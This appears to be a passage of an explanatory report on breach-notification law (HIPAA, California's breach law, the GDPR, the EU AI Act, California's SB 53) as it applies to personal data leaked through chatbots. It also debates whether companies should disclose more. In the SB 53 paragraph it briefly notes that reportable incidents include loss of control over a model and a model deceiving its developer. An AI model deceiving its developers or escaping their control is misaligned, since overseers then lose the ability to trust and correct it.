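The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. HIPAA presumes that any use or disclosure its privacy rules forbid is a breach, unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The organisation must consider at least four factors:

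- how sensitive the information is and how easily it identifies someone
- who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

This presumption helps the patient when records are missing. If an American clerk pasted the letter into a personal chatbot account, the clinic would have to justify not telling the patient. It might be able to do so with the provider's access logs and proof of deletion, but it could not rely on the provider's silence.

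HIPAA also treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. A clinic that left its security alerts unread for a year could therefore miss the deadline for a leak it had never noticed. The GDPR has a similar but less direct effect, because it requires organisations to detect breaches.

California's general breach law requires a business to tell Californians when an unauthorised person has acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired, their computerised data. The law covers a person's name combined with certain other information, such as a Social Security number or medical information, if the data wasn't encrypted. A stolen database of prompts meets this test, but one that was open to the internet may not if nothing suggests that anyone copied it. The clerk's prompt is also a doubtful case, because the provider received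 the letter from an employee who was allowed to have it.

| | GDPR | HIPAA | California's general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the time starts | The controller is aware | The organisation knew or should have known | The business discovers the breach or hears of it |
| Telling the victim | Without undue delay, if the risk is high | Without unreasonable delay, within 60 days | Within 30 days |
| Telling the authorities | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 60 days for 500 people or more; once a year for smaller breaches | Within 15 days of telling the victims, if there are more than 500 |

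California's 30-day limit took effect in January 2026.

### Company secrets

These laws protect information about people. If an employee pastes another company's product plans into a chatbot, neither the GDPR nor the American breach laws require anyone to warn that company unless the plans also contain personal data. Trade secret law lets an owner sue over misuse, but generally doesn't require anyone to tell the owner about a leak.

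Many confidentiality agreements and service contracts do require notice of a leak, so a business partner may be told even when the law doesn't require it. American public companies must also tell investors about cybersecurity incidents that are material to their business. That rule protects shareholders, and a supplier whose designs were in the stolen files may still not be told.

### Rules on AI incidents

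The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of AI systems to report "serious incidents" to the authorities, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Most of the definition concerns physical harm, damage to property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure, but it also includes "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak could count as a serious incident.

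This duty applies to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit assessment. A program that summarises a clinic's letters would not normally count as high-risk. The duty also has little practical effect yet. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). Its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for most, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

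Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They would arguably have to report a model that recited thousands of medical records, but a few lines of one patient's letter seem unlikely to count as a serious incident. This duty does not require anyone to tell the patients affected.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is less relevant to quiet leaks. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious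 injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A quiet leak of private data would almost never meet any of these conditions, and the reports are confidential.

### Should companies disclose more?

The EU is considering a change that would reduce the number of breach reports. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring a report to the authority only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk. According to Bright Defense, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both changes, arguing that they would reduce administrative work without weakening protection.

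On 21 October 2026, national governments agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that they prefer national reporting portals to a single European one, and that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. For now, the 72-hour rule still applies.

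There are good reasons to want fewer reports. The Dutch authority received 39,407 in 2025, about 108 a day, and only 2,428 of those breaches came from cyberattacks. Every minor report takes time that staff could spend on a serious one. Warnings can also distress people without helping them. After hackers stole data from a Dutch laboratory that tested for cervical cancer, more than a million people received a notice. One of them said she felt powerless when she learned that some of the data was on the dark web, and asked how she could protect herself. Victims of other breaches told the authority that companies had warned them about fraud but hadn't made clear what else they could do.

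A patient who learns that a chatbot company briefly held their letter has even fewer options. If vendors had to warn everyone whose data a fixed flaw might have exposed, they could end up notifying millions of people who had lost nothing, and many of them would probably stop reading the notices.

But people who receive no notice can't protect themselves. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026), a study of municipal employees who misused personal data, makes this point about victims who had not been told. If told, the patient could be suspicious of a caller who mentioned the diagnosis, and could complain or seek compensation. The study also urges municipalities to share their experiences of breaches, even if this does some harm to their reputation, so that others can detect similar ones.

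Wider reporting would also improve the statistics, which omit most leaks that cause no visible damage. In June 2026, the EDPB adopted a common template for breach reports, which should make national figures easier to compare. Regulators could count leaks through chatbots and agents if the forms included a question about them. The figures would still leave out undetected leaks, and they could rise simply because companies had started looking harder.

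The Commission's proposal would also remove a safeguard. At present, an authority sees many breaches that the controller considers moderately risky, and it can order the controller to tell the victims. If only high-risk breaches had to be reported, a controller that underestimated the risk might tell neither the authority nor the victims. The Dutch authority corrected the IT supplier's mistake because the supplier had reported the attack.

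There is therefore a stronger case for reporting widely to authorities than for warning every possible victim. Officials can sort through uncertain reports without alarming anyone, and the GDPR has no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Once a flaw is fixed, the most useful people to tell are the vendor's customers, who could search their own logs before those logs expire.
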